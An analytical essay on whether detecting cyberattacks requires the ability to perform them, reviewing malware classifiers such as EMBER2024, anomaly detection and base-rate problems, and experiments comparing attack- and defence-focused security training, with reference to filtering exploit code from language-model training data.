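Judging a particular case correctly also doesn't mean that a model can produce the answer in that case. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) tested models on whether replies suited their context, for example whether a reply to a question about the current king of France points out that there isn't one. Many models were much better at judging such replies than at giving them, but a correct judgement didn't reliably predict a correct reply to the same item. A model can also produce a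 correct answer but reject it when asked to judge it. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model whose most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but which answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

### One small function

In security, the computational reason applies best when somebody supplies an exploit. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives three conditions for a good checker: its verdicts track the truth, it takes far less work than producing a candidate, and nobody can learn to fool it. By that account, only a few things qualify, such as proof checkers, the rules of games and the execution of programs. Running a supplied exploit on a test copy of the system qualifies as program execution. Judging whether an attachment is malicious is different, because usually no experiment settles it and attackers are always trying to fool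 the judge.

A small example shows how quickly the advantage disappears when nobody supplies the exploit. Suppose that Planner lets each firm store 1,000,000,000 bytes and uses this function to decide whether a new file fits:

```
fits(used, new):
    total = used + new
    return total <= 1,000,000,000
```

The numbers are 32-bit, so they run from 0 to 4,294,967,295 and then start again at 0. A customer reports that her firm had used 900,000,000 bytes and Planner still accepted a file of 4,000,000,000. Checking the report takes one run. The true total is 4,900,000,000, but the computer gets 605,032,704, which is under the limit, so the function accepts the file. The person checking needs to know the storage rule, but doesn't need to have thought of the input or even understand why it works.

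A single input that breaks the rule is enough to confirm a flaw. Without the report, someone has to find such an input, which isn't hard in this case. For a firm that has used 900,000,000 bytes, about one in five possible file sizes gets past the limit, so a program that tried sizes at random would probably find one within a few attempts. But a tester who tried only ordinary file sizes would never find one.

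Now suppose that Planner's programmers replace the last two lines:

```
return used <= 1,000,000,000 and new <= 1,000,000,000 - used
```

Showing that the function is now safe means ruling out a failure on every input, and there are about 18 quintillion possible pairs. Testing all of them at a billion runs per second would take almost 600 years. A million random tests without a failure would show that bad inputs are rare, but not that there are none. So, unlike the flaw, the function's safety can't be shown with a quick experiment.

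A short argument can cover every pair, though. If the firm has used no more than the limit, the subtraction cannot go below zero, so nothing wraps around and the comparison is equivalent to the rule. If the firm has used more, the function refuses. A person can make this argument without having exploited anything. But it works because the function is tiny and someone has written down the rule. Nobody wrote down that Planner's customers must not delete each other's projects, and a large application has thousands of functions that affect one another. For programs in general, proofs much like Cohen's show that no automatic method can always decide such questions.

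A reviewer can also recognize a flaw that she could not exploit. Suppose a dishonest programmer adds a line to the function so that it accepts a file of any size if the attached note has a certain fingerprint. The fingerprint comes from a cryptographic hash, a calculation that is easy to do but that nobody knows how to reverse. A reviewer who reads the line will see that whoever chose the note can get around the size limit, but neither she nor the best exploit writer in the world could work out what the note is.

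## Malware classifiers, which detect but cannot attack

A typical antivirus company receives over 350,000 suspicious programs a day, according to *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (Aonzo, Han and colleagues, 2023). People can't read that many, so software does most of the sorting, using both fixed rules and classifiers that learn from labelled examples. These classifiers are the simplest test of whether recognizing an attack requires the ability to carry one out, because a classifier outputs only one number, an estimate of how likely a file is to be malicious.

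### How to build one

The best-known public example is EMBER, a series of datasets for training malware classifiers. The original, *EMBER* (2018), described 1.1 million Windows programs and came with a simple classifier that outperformed a neural network trained on the files' raw bytes. The newest edition, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), covers 3.2 million files, mostly Windows programs. The files first appeared between September 2023 and December 2024 on VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products.

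The first step is to label the files. Joyce and colleagues took their labels from the antivirus products. They labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it and harmless if none did, and discarded the rest. They collected the verdicts at least 90 days after each file first appeared, which gave the antivirus companies time to catch up.

Next, a program reduces each file to 2,568 numbers, called features, without running it. Some features describe the header, which tells Windows how to load the program. Others record how often each byte value occurs, whether the file contains certain text patterns, and how many certificates are in its digital signature, if it has one. The fake Planner import tool might lack a signature and contain a large block of random-looking data, which often means its author compressed or encrypted part of the file.

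Other classifiers also use features from a sandbox, an isolated computer where researchers run a suspicious program and record what it does. Some malware does nothing if it detects a test environment, so for *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) installed popular applications and ordinary-looking files in their sandbox. They ran each program for up to five minutes and logged its files, processes and network connections.

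The EMBER2024 classifier is a set of boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and each path through the questions ends in a number. Training builds one small tree that separates malicious from harmless files as well as it can, then adds more trees, each of which corrects some of the remaining errors. For a classifier with 500 trees, as in EMBER2024, the estimate is:

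score = t₁(file) + t₂(file) + … + t₅₀₀(file)

P(malicious | file) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

If there were only three trees and they gave the import tool 1.2, 0.9 and −0.4, its score would be 1.7 and the estimate about 85%. That estimate depends on half of all files being malicious, as in the training data. Few inboxes have that much malware, so whoever runs the classifier usually ignores the percentage and sets a threshold based on how many false alarms people will tolerate.

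The choice of threshold matters a lot. In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026), a boosted-tree classifier caught 97.5% of malware with a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless files, and 91.25% with one that flagged 0.1%. Suppose Planner's customers receive 100,000 attachments, of which 100 are malicious. The looser threshold would give them about 97 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, and the stricter one about 91 real alarms and 100 false ones. Most customers would probably prefer the stricter threshold.

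Nobody has to build an attack in this process. Researchers don't have to distribute malware either, since Joyce and colleagues published the features, labels and identifiers but not the files. Anyone can train a detector from these, but they couldn't rebuild a working program from a file's 2,568 feature values.

The finished classifier can't build an attack either, and it is little help to someone trying to build one. Unlike a checker that can judge each step of an exploit, it only measures how much a file resembles known malware, not whether the file does anything. Searching for high-scoring files would probably produce many useless files with strange headers. An attacker who already has working malware can use a classifier to find a version it doesn't detect, but that is a different skill from making the malware.

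### How well they do on unfamiliar malware

Joyce and colleagues trained their classifier on the first 52 weeks of files and tested it on the next 12. It caught 94.48% of the malware while flagging 1% of the harmless files. They then ran two harder tests. The first used 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal initially detected. The second used 2,709 files from 75 malware families (groups of related malicious programs) absent from the training data.

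They scored these tests by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1. The score was 0.997 on the ordinary test, 0.57 on the initially undetected files and 0.90 on the new families. They concluded that performance "clearly degrades" on new families.

New malware is probably harder to recognize, but this measure can't show that, because it depends on the share of files that are malicious. That share was half in the ordinary test, about 2% in the test on undetected files and under 1% in the test on new families, so the score would fall even if the new malware were no harder to recognize. Random guessing would score about 0.02 on the undetected files and 0.01 on the new families, so scores of 0.57 and 0.90 are much better than they look.

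A fairer comparison is how often the classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious file a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It did so 99.7% of the time on the ordinary test and 95.4% on the undetected files. It got the order wrong about fifteen times as often on the undetected files, but could still recognize most files that every antivirus product had missed. Joyce and colleagues don't give this figure for the new families.

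Dambra and colleagues have better evidence that new families are harder. They trained on 670 families and a collection of harmless programs. Using only features of the file itself, their classifier was 95.7% accurate on families it had trained on and 81.5% accurate on new ones. Sandbox features did worse on the familiar families, partly because many programs did little during the run, but better on the new ones, at 89.8%. They lost this advantage on another set of malicious files, which the researchers' labelling tool couldn't assign to any family. On that set, the file's own features were 94.3% accurate and sandbox features 80.5%. The results therefore only partly support the idea that behaviour is a more lasting sign of malware than appearance, as Ledin's argument about what an attacker can change would suggest. Using both kinds of feature gave the best result on both sets, with 90.8% on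 the new families and 98.5% on the unassigned files.

Packing hinders malware classifiers less than one might expect. A packed program keeps its real code compressed or encrypted until it runs, so reading the file reveals little of what the program does. At least 22% of the malware in the 670 families was packed, but Dambra and colleagues found practically no correlation (0.015) between how much of a family was packed and how accurately the classifier detected it. Common packers leave parts of the file unchanged, and weak encryption can turn one distinctive sequence of bytes into another, so the classifier can recognize a packed file without access to the code that does the damage. However, the researchers could identify only known packers, and an attacker's custom packer might hide malware better.

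These results fall between the predictions of the two sides of the debate over teaching students to write viruses. Classifiers lose accuracy on new malware families, as Ledin would expect, but they don't fail on them. None of these studies compared the classifiers with a detector designed by someone who writes malware.

### People and classifiers on the same 20 files

Aonzo and colleagues compared classifiers with people directly. In their online game, "Detect Me If You Can!", players had an hour to classify 20 Windows programs, 11 malicious and 9 harmless. For each program, the player started with a blank report and could open up to 15 kinds of information, such as its network traffic, its digital signature or the processes it started. Players lost a point for each non-empty one they opened, so they had reason to open only what they needed. A wrong answer scored nothing, and the final score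 rose with the number of correct answers.

The researchers analysed the games of 110 players. The 38 experts worked mainly in security companies, and the 72 novices were students with at least some background in malware analysis.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average correct answers, out of 20 | 16.1 | 13.7 |
| Range of correct answers | 13–19 | 8–19 |
| Average time | 29 minutes | 44 minutes |
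| Average number of items opened over the game | 82.0 | 81.7 |

Guessing would get 10 of the 20 right on average, and nobody got all 20. Among the experts, years of experience did not correlate significantly with results.

Experts and novices looked at much the same information. Their five most common choices were network traffic, antivirus verdicts, processes, file activity and the signature, in slightly different orders. The experts did better because they read this evidence more quickly and accurately. For example, WinDirStat is a harmless program that shows what is filling up a disk. It reads many files, as ransomware does, and the researchers had added misleading antivirus verdicts to its report to suggest that it was ransomware. But the report also shows that it never writes to a file, which ransomware has to do. Of the players who looked at the antivirus verdicts, 82% of the experts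 but only about a third of the novices classified it correctly.

Knowing about attacks can also mislead. The researchers wrote a harmless program that opens websites when the user presses certain keys. It intercepts keystrokes the same way some keyloggers (programs that secretly record typing) do, and most experts called it malicious. Most experts also misjudged a component of the game *Fallout 4* and a virus that attaches itself to other programs. Novices did considerably better than experts on two of these three files, perhaps because the novices were guessing.

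The study therefore shows that experience with malware helps people recognize it. It doesn't show that writing malware helps, because the researchers didn't record which players could write any.

Aonzo and colleagues trained two classifiers on 21,944 sandbox reports, half of them from malware. One was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and the other was a small neural network. Neither received the antivirus verdicts, because the researchers had used these to choose and label the training files. Given all the other information about each program, the random forest classified 17 of the 20 correctly and the neural network 16, about as well as the average expert.

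Both classifiers reached their results by relying most on the file's resources, the section that holds icons and menus and where malware authors often hide other programs. Players in both groups opened that section least often. But the classifiers also missed a piece of adware whose report showed it contacting a malicious web address. Every expert who got this file right had looked at its network traffic. A person can look up an address or remember it, while the classifiers could use only what was in their training reports.

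The researchers then retrained both classifiers on the five kinds of information that experts used most, leaving out the antivirus verdicts, and again on the top seven. They replayed rounds from the five best experts, giving each classifier only the information the expert had opened. With five kinds, the random forest got 4 of 8 files right and the neural network 3 of 8. With seven, each got 5 of 13. The experts had classified all of these files correctly. Aonzo and colleagues describe the classifiers' accuracy as worse than random guessing.

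This is true of most of the scores, but the samples are tiny. Someone tossing a coin would get five or fewer of 13 files right about 29% of the time, so the classifiers may have been performing no better than chance. The result also doesn't show that the information experts favour is useless to a classifier. On the large collection of reports, the retrained classifiers still ranked a malicious file above a harmless one 94% to 97% of the time. In the replays, though, most experts had opened no more than three kinds of information, and the researchers filled the gaps with the most common value in the training data. A classifier cannot tell these filler values from real observations. Training on reports with random gaps might have fixed much of this, but the study used only existing methods.

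So the replays mostly show that people cope better with missing evidence. An expert who sees a program encrypt every document on the disk can stop looking for evidence, while a classifier of this kind needs a value for every feature.

### Why they go out of date

Attackers change their malware to add functions or avoid detection, so a classifier trained on last year's files slowly loses accuracy. Researchers call this concept drift. It was small over the 12 weeks of the EMBER2024 test but is easier to see over longer periods. *AsmRAG* (2026) tested an EMBER-type classifier on four successive groups of files from June 2023 to December 2024, and the classifier's F1 score fell from 0.948 to 0.936, 0.922 and 0.905. The paper's own system looks for known malicious code that does the same thing as code in the new file, and its score fell only from 0.968 to 0.951. This is some evidence that detectors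 stay accurate longer if they track what code does, although it comes from the people who built the system.

Researchers can accidentally hide drift by shuffling files before splitting them into training and test sets, because the classifier then trains on some files that are newer than the ones it is tested on. TESSERACT, a study of Android malware classifiers, found that this kind of mixing inflates results, according to *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026). Dambra and colleagues and Aonzo and colleagues both shuffled their files, so their ordinary accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high.

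Sorting files by age is also difficult, because attackers often falsify the compilation date that a Windows program normally contains. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) found that dates in EMBER2024 were about as unreliable in harmless files as in malicious ones, partly because some software companies deliberately replace the date so that building a program twice gives identical files. The ratio in Bayes' rule for a wrong date is therefore close to 1, so a wrong date is almost no help in telling whether a file is malicious. Someone who knows that attackers falsify dates might treat an implausible date as a sign of malware, and only a comparison with harmless files could show that the sign is a bad one.

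The usual remedy for drift is retraining. In 400 experiments, *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) found that retraining only when the incoming files had changed noticeably was much more accurate than never retraining, and nearly as accurate as retraining on a fixed schedule. Software can detect such a change without labels, but retraining still requires them, and *Trident* (2026) points out that having experts label new samples is slow and expensive.

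Most researchers take their labels from antivirus products, and some of these labels are wrong. When Dambra and colleagues rechecked their files 54 days after collection ended, 9.7% were labeled as a different malware family. In EMBER2024, a malicious file that no product ever flags is labeled harmless, so the classifier learns the mistake and the test counts it as correct. A high score therefore means that a classifier matches the verdicts of antivirus products, which are usually right.

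Borrowed labels also make it harder to tell how much skill it takes to recognize malware. The classifier has none of an analyst's skills, but it learns from verdicts that partly reflect the work of analysts, some of whom could probably write malware. It's doubtful that analysts need that ability, since Sophos built a successful antivirus business while refusing to hire virus writers.

### What this means for a language model

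Malware classifiers recognize attacks without being able to produce them, but they seem to need plenty of examples. Dambra and colleagues also trained on a smaller and less even collection, with 4,821 malicious files instead of 16,611 and only one file from many of the families. Accuracy on files like those in the collection barely changed. On new families, accuracy fell from 81.5% to 65.3% for the classifier that used the file's own features, and from 90.8% to 63.7% for the one that also used sandbox features. Some of this drop may be because harmless files outnumbered malicious ones by more than three to one in training, which makes a classifier more likely to label a file harmless. But the results suggest that a model trained on few examples of malware might test well on familiar kinds and do badly on new ones.

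Removing exploit code from a language model's training data would not necessarily remove these examples. Most malware, like the fake import tool, doesn't need an exploit. Only 2,991 of the more than 1.6 million malicious files in EMBER2024 are tagged as exploiting a particular vulnerability, although the tags come from antivirus products and surely miss some. A model trained without exploit code, but with descriptions and examples of other malware, might lose little of its ability to classify files. Removing malware in general would probably reduce that ability more.

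The developer could also train the language model without any malware and let it call a separate classifier. The model would receive a score for the attachment, and the malware examples would stay with whoever trained the classifier. This should sort attachments about as well as the classifier does.

A classifier would work less well for explaining malicious files than for detecting them. Ana can't learn from a classifier's score what the import tool did or which passwords she needs to change. Some of the most useful features are short runs of bytes that even an expert can't interpret. Joyce and colleagues' classifiers named a file's malware family correctly 68% of the time, and those that predicted a file's behaviours from a list of 92 had an average F1 score of only 0.13. To explain a file, a language model would need other sources, such as a sandbox report and a general understanding of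 how Windows programs behave.

Malware changes over time, so withholding examples from training hurts defenders somewhat less. No model has seen malware that appeared after its training ended, so a defender who asks about this week's malware has to supply the evidence whether or not the model's training data was filtered. The unfiltered model would still have an advantage when the new program resembles an old one, which it often does, since over a third of the malicious files in EMBER2024's training and test sets came from 12 families.

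## Anomaly detection, which knows no attacks

A malware classifier can't make malware, but it learns from examples of it. An anomaly detector doesn't need such examples, because it learns only what ordinary activity looks like. If anomaly detectors worked well on their own, they would be the best evidence that attacking and defending are separate skills.

The computer scientist Dorothy Denning set out the general idea in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She assumed that someone who exploits a flaw has to use the system abnormally, so abnormal use can reveal a break-in. Her detector keeps a statistical profile of each user. One of its tests raises an alarm when a measurement falls too many standard deviations (a measure of how much it usually varies) from its average. If a Planner account deletes an average of five projects a month, with a standard deviation of two, and the limit is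 four standard deviations, the detector flags any month with more than 13 deletions. The test works the same way for any flaw or attack.

Denning's model led to the Intrusion Detection Expert System, the first well-known anomaly detector. Roden (2019) notes in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* that the system also used rules describing known bad behaviour.

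### Learning what a program normally does

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues at the University of New Mexico developed a purer version in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996). They modeled it on the immune system because it attacks foreign cells it has never encountered. They monitored programs instead of users. A program must ask the operating system to open a file or start another program, and each such request is a system call. The order of these calls varies over a long run, but short sequences of them repeat.

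In their worked example, a program makes eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. (The call mmap places a file in memory, and getrlimit asks how much of a resource the program may use.) For each call, the method records which calls came one, two and three places later:

| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
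| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | |

Suppose the program runs again and its fourth call is open instead of mmap. Four pairs in the new run are missing from the table, including an open directly followed by another open. A run of eight calls contains 18 such pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4 out of 18, or 22%.

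Forrest and colleagues applied this to sendmail, a program that delivers mail on Unix computers. They sent 112 varied test messages, including long, encrypted, forwarded and bounced ones. The messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct table entries, and new entries almost stopped appearing after the first 3,000 calls, so normal behaviour was small enough to write down. Other ordinary programs had mismatch rates of roughly 5% to 32% against sendmail's table.

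The researchers then ran known attacks on sendmail and on lpr, a printing program with its own table. These are the mismatch rates when they compared calls over stretches of 11:

| What happened | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|
| Attack that made sendmail add text to a protected file | 5.2% |
| Attack that ran the attacker's code inside sendmail (four runs) | 1.7% to 5.3% |
| Attack that wrote files through an old mail address | 0.3% |
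| Attack that made lpr overwrite a file | 2.2% |
| Two attacks that failed because the flaw had been repaired | 0.6% and 2.7% |
| Two accounts forwarding mail to each other in a loop | 2.3% |

Every attack left a trace, though the tables contained nothing from an attack. This is a success for the separate-skills view. But the mail loop, a harmless mistake, scored higher than two of the successful attacks and one run of a third, so no single threshold would have caught all the attacks without also flagging the loop. Forrest and colleagues didn't set a threshold and hadn't yet tried the method on a mail server in regular use, so the experiment gives little evidence about false alarms. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji later collected normal behaviour from programs in everyday use as well, in *Lightweight Intrusion Detection for Networked Operating Systems*.

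The detector's builders also used what they knew about attacks. They monitored only programs that run with full administrative privileges, because those can do the most damage, and they needed attacks to test the method. But they could test it with existing attack scripts, and deciding which programs are dangerous doesn't require having broken into one.

The method would miss Ben, because Planner's server presumably makes the same calls in the same order whether he deletes his own project or Ana's, and the method ignores the details of each call, such as which file or record it concerns. Forrest and colleagues expected it to miss intruders who use someone else's account, and also attacks that take a file in the moment before a program restricts access to it. In both cases the program behaves normally. Attackers can also imitate normal behaviour. Inoue and Somayaji (2007) found that recording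 pairs of calls, as in the table above, produces significantly fewer false alarms than recording whole sequences, but may make such imitation easier.

### Why rare attacks make alarms unreliable

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows why even a detector that flags only 0.1% of harmless activity usually isn't very good. Its example is a small site with a few dozen computers that logs 1,000,000 events a day. The site suffers two intrusions a day, each of which leaves about ten events in the log, so about 20 of the million events belong to attacks.

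Suppose the detector flags 90% of the attack events and 0.1% of the rest. It raises 18 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones:

precision = 18 / (18 + 1,000) ≈ 1.8%

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. An attack event is 900 times as likely to raise an alarm as a harmless one (90% against 0.1%), so an alarm is strong evidence of an attack. But harmless events outnumber attack events by about 50,000 to 1, so after an alarm the odds are still about 55 to 1 that the event is harmless.

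Better recall barely helps. A detector that caught all 20 attack events would have a precision of 2.0%. Only a lower false-positive rate makes much difference:

| Harmless events flagged | False alarms a day | Precision at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 15% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 64% |

Axelsson thought a detector should raise only about one false alarm per 100,000 events, as in the last row, because people stop trusting an alarm that is wrong more than half the time. The anomaly detectors he reviewed flagged harmless events at least ten times too often. Some signature-based detectors came close to his target, though he doubted their test results would carry over to real networks.

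These numbers are assumptions, and a site with more attacks or fewer logged events would do better. But they seem realistic. According to Roden, the monitoring system at the University of North Carolina Wilmington raised about 100 alarms a day, and the university had two to four real incidents a day. Even if every incident set off exactly one alarm, only 2% to 4% of the alarms were real.

One way to reduce the problem is to monitor something very regular. Axelsson noted that a statistical model of system-call sequences, which another group had tested on nine programs, came close to his target. Another way is to wait for several signs. If two detectors like the one above made their mistakes independently, requiring both to raise an alarm would leave about 16 real alarms and one false one. Their mistakes are rarely independent, though. When Planner's administrators install a new version, the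 program makes unfamiliar calls, sends unfamiliar traffic and runs at an unusual hour, so several detectors may raise an alarm together.

Defenders can also configure a detector to ignore whatever keeps causing false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet*, a 2026 paper on rules for detecting known attacks, argues that such exceptions accumulate and persist in rule collections. Anomaly detectors need exceptions at least as often, and every exception can let an attack go unnoticed.

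### Unusual is not the same as malicious

The base rate explains why most alarms are false, but not how to tell which ones are real. Network-security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson took up that question in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) while investigating why organizations rarely used anomaly detection on their networks despite decades of research.

Part of their answer is that machine learning is good at finding things that resemble earlier examples, as a malware classifier does. An anomaly detector has to find things that resemble nothing in its records, and treating all of them as suspicious assumes that the records cover everything normal. Real networks change too much for that assumption to hold, because people start new projects, install new software and move large files for good reasons.

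Their other main point is that an alarm has to mean something to the person who receives it. An alarm may report that an account transferred an unusual amount of data, but the person on duty needs to know whether this was an attack and, if so, what the attacker did. The detector's records contain neither answer, a problem Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap. The answer also depends on the site's policy, since one company may forbid a transfer that is routine at another. The analysts whom Goodall and colleagues interviewed closed this gap largely with knowledge of their own networks, such as which machines ran a web server.

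Sommer and Paxson advised researchers using machine learning to choose a particular kind of attack, work out what traces it leaves, and build a narrow detector for those traces. This is good advice, but it gives up the idea of a detector that needs no knowledge of attacks. Someone has to know, for example, that a thief with a stolen password will often log in from a place the real user could not have reached in time. Knowing how an attack works is the weakest sense of being able to carry one out, and it doesn't require ever having stolen a password.

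The discovery of the backdoor in xz Utils, a widely used compression tool, also began with an anomaly. An engineer noticed that logins had become slow, and he had to investigate the cause before he knew it was an attack.

### What false alarms do to the people who read them

In 2000 Axelsson could find no experiments on how security analysts cope with false alarms, so he relied on studies of power stations and factories. Layman and Roden (2023) ran such an experiment, reported in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. They recruited people from computing-related mailing lists, two security courses and the IT security office at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, and analysed the results of 51 of them.

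Each participant played a junior analyst and judged 50 simulated alarms, each triggered by a user logging in from two distant cities within a short time, such as Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. The participant also saw how many logins had failed, what kind of internet provider each came from, and how likely it was that the user had a VPN, a service that can make someone appear to be elsewhere. A written guide gave typical travel times and a level of concern for each place. The participant then either passed the alarm to a senior analyst or dismissed it. The alarms came from a dataset described in *Cry Wolf* (2020) and derived from real alarms at the same university.

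Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. No one in either group knew the rate in advance or learned whether their answers were right.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms out of 50 | 25 | 7 |
| Median recall (the paper's "sensitivity") | 83% | 86% |
| Median precision | 80% | 33% |
| Median time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
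| Average share of correct decisions | 75% | 76% |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in recall was not. False alarms may still reduce recall, since the second group had only seven real alarms to find and its average recall was lower (69% against 78%), although its median was slightly higher.

The fall in precision is again mostly due to the base rate, rather than to false alarms making people worse at judging. The published averages imply that the first group wrongly passed on about 28% of its false alarms and the second group about 23%. Someone who passed on 78% of the real alarms and 28% of the false ones in both sets would have a precision of about 74% on the first and 31% on the second, which is close to what happened. The implied figures don't support Layman and Roden's suggestion that the first group was better at spotting false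 alarms because it was more used to real ones.

The extra time can't be explained in the same way. The second group took about 21 seconds over each alarm and the first group about 16. One explanation Layman and Roden offer is that people who see few real alarms take longer to learn what a real one looks like. They cite an earlier experiment by Dutt and others, which trained some participants on alarms that were 52% real and others on alarms that were 12% real. When both groups then judged the same mixture, those trained on the 52% set found more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. So people seem to get better at recognizing attacks just by looking at examples.

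The experiment was short, used one simple kind of alarm, and probably involved few experienced analysts. Even its harder condition was much easier than Axelsson's scenario, where 98% of alarms are false. Layman and Roden cite Sawyer and Hancock's phishing study, in which people did miss more attacks, but only when 99% of the messages were harmless.

### Language models reading logs

A language model can serve as an anomaly detector because it learns to predict what comes next, and an anomaly is something it would not have predicted. DeepLog, which Min Du and colleagues presented in 2017, trained a neural network on logs of normal operation and flagged any entry that the network did not rank among the likely next ones. A larger model might predict better, but its precision would still depend on the base rate.

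A language model may be more useful for reviewing the alarms. Suppose it received the 1,018 alarms from the earlier calculation, kept 90% of the real ones and dismissed 99% of the false ones. It would pass on about 16 real alarms and 10 false ones, which a person could check in a morning. Dismissing 99% would be hard, because the false alarms come from the harmless events that were most like attacks by the first detector's measure.

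To do this, the model would need to look up local facts. If an alarm goes off because Planner's backup server sent a huge file abroad at night, the company's records may show that it stores its backups there. If they don't, the model needs to know that thieves often copy a company's data before demanding a ransom, but not how the thieves got into the server. A model trained without exploit code could probably still do most of this work. If the developer also removed ordinary descriptions of attacks, the model could report the transfer as unusual but would have trouble recognizing it as a theft.

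## Whether people with attacking experience detect better

Reviewing a detector's alarms requires some knowledge of attacks, so people who have carried out attacks might review alarms best. Ledin expected this of students who wrote viruses. The ideal test would give a random half of a group practice in attacking, then compare how well the two halves detect attacks.

Researchers have mostly made easier comparisons, such as experts against novices, or students who happen to attack well against students who don't. These usually measure general security knowledge, which includes more than attacking skill. In the malware-classification game, experts did better than novices, but nobody recorded which experts could write malware.

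### Knowing security and knowing the network

Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015), in *Effects of cyber security knowledge on attack detection*, built a simplified intrusion detection system and had people with and without security knowledge use it. The participants judged whether individual events on a small network were malicious, and whether a whole sequence of events was an attack. Those who knew more about networks and security caught more of the malicious events and raised fewer false alarms, so they weren't just flagging more events. Their knowledge helped less when they judged whole sequences. Ben-Asher and Gonzalez concluded that judging a sequence also takes knowledge of the particular network, which fits what Goodall and colleagues heard from working analysts.

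Saeed (2024), in *Comparing the influence of cybersecurity knowledge on attack detection*, ran a similar experiment in Sudan with 35 students and 40 security professionals. Each scenario had 20 network events, 7 of them malicious. The professionals flagged 55% of the malicious events and 15% of the harmless ones, while the students flagged 44% and 18%. These rates imply a precision of about 66% for the professionals and 57% for the students. As in the earlier study, the groups differed less when they had to decide whether the network was under attack. Students were more inclined than professionals to declare an attack after spotting only a few malicious events, but this doesn't show that they were right more often.

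The comparison between Saeed's groups is weak because the two groups took different tests. The students judged ten scenarios in a university computer room, and the professionals judged three online. According to the paper's summary, the students' scenarios involved phishing, malware and denial-of-service attacks, while the professionals' involved more advanced attacks. If so, the professionals' lead may understate their advantage, but there's no way to tell by how much.

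The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. Thirty-five students who each judged 10 scenarios of 20 events would have made 7,000 judgements, and 40 professionals who each judged three such scenarios would have made 2,400, but Saeed reports 11,000 and 1,200. Those totals would fit 55 students and 20 professionals, which also add up to 75 people. Either the group sizes or the totals must be wrong, so the percentages deserve little weight.

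Neither experiment measured attacking skill. Saeed's questionnaire asked about things like experience in network operations, security incidents handled and use of intrusion detection systems, so the professionals may or may not have included skilled attackers. The two experiments support the claim that knowing about security helps people judge single events, which nobody in the debate over virus-writing classes denied.

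### A course in attacking and a course in defending

Mink (2009), in *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit* (a comparison of ways to teach IT security), came closer to the ideal test by randomly assigning practice in attacking. In March 2007 he and his colleagues taught two three-day courses at RWTH Aachen University to about 40 students, one emphasizing attacks and the other defence. He used a written test to divide the students into those with more and those with less prior knowledge, then split each group at random between the courses. He did not tell the students that there were two kinds of course.

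Both courses had the same lectures but different exercises. In the part on software flaws, the attack students spent extra time exploiting faulty programs, while the defence students read source code and corrected it. In the part on malware, the attack students spent extra time on rootkits (software that hides an intruder's presence), while the defence students practised searching for them.

At the end, every student received the same Linux computer and was asked to imagine having just taken over its administration. Mink had planted twelve problems on it. Some were signs of an intruder, such as a real rootkit and a program that was recording network traffic. Others were careless settings, such as weak passwords and log files that any user could change. One was a harmless file that made a scanning tool report a rootkit, which Mink included to see whether students trusted their tools blindly.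 Students also had three configuration tasks. Each of the 15 items was worth one point, with half a point for a partial solution.

| Average score | Attack course | Defence course |
|---|---|---|
| Final test, all students (out of 15) | 6.11 | 5.70 |
| Final test, less prior knowledge | 5.41 | 5.45 |
| Final test, more prior knowledge | 6.82 | 5.96 |
| Written knowledge test before the course (out of 41) | 19.6 | 19.9 |
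| Written knowledge test after the course (out of 41) | 28.2 | 25.5 |

The attack students did slightly better on the final test, by 0.41 points. If the courses were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 53% of the time. The attack course seemed to help only the students who already knew a lot, but that pattern could also easily be chance (a 49% probability, calculated the same way).

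Such a small study can't show that the two courses were equally good, either. Mink's published margins of error are compatible with the attack course lowering students' scores by about 0.9 points or raising them by about 1.7, a 30% improvement. If the true difference were 0.41 points, a study would need over 400 students in each course to have a good chance of detecting it.

Mink ranked the problems by how often and how early each group found them. The defence students tended to check for weak passwords and unnecessary network services first. The attack students looked for rootkits earlier, and they found the program recording network traffic earlier and more often, even though the defence students were the ones who had practised finding both. Mink suspected that the attack students had a better sense of which threats were real.

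This is the best evidence in the study for Ledin's side, since recognizing an intrusion depends on thinking to look for one. It is still weak, because Mink did not test the rankings for significance, and with twelve problems and about twenty students in each course, some differences in order were bound to appear by chance.

The attack students also gained more on the written test, about 8.6 points compared with 5.6. Mink tested only the final test for significance, but his margins of error imply that a gap this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The written test measured what students knew about security, such as which protocols send data unencrypted, and not whether they could find anything.

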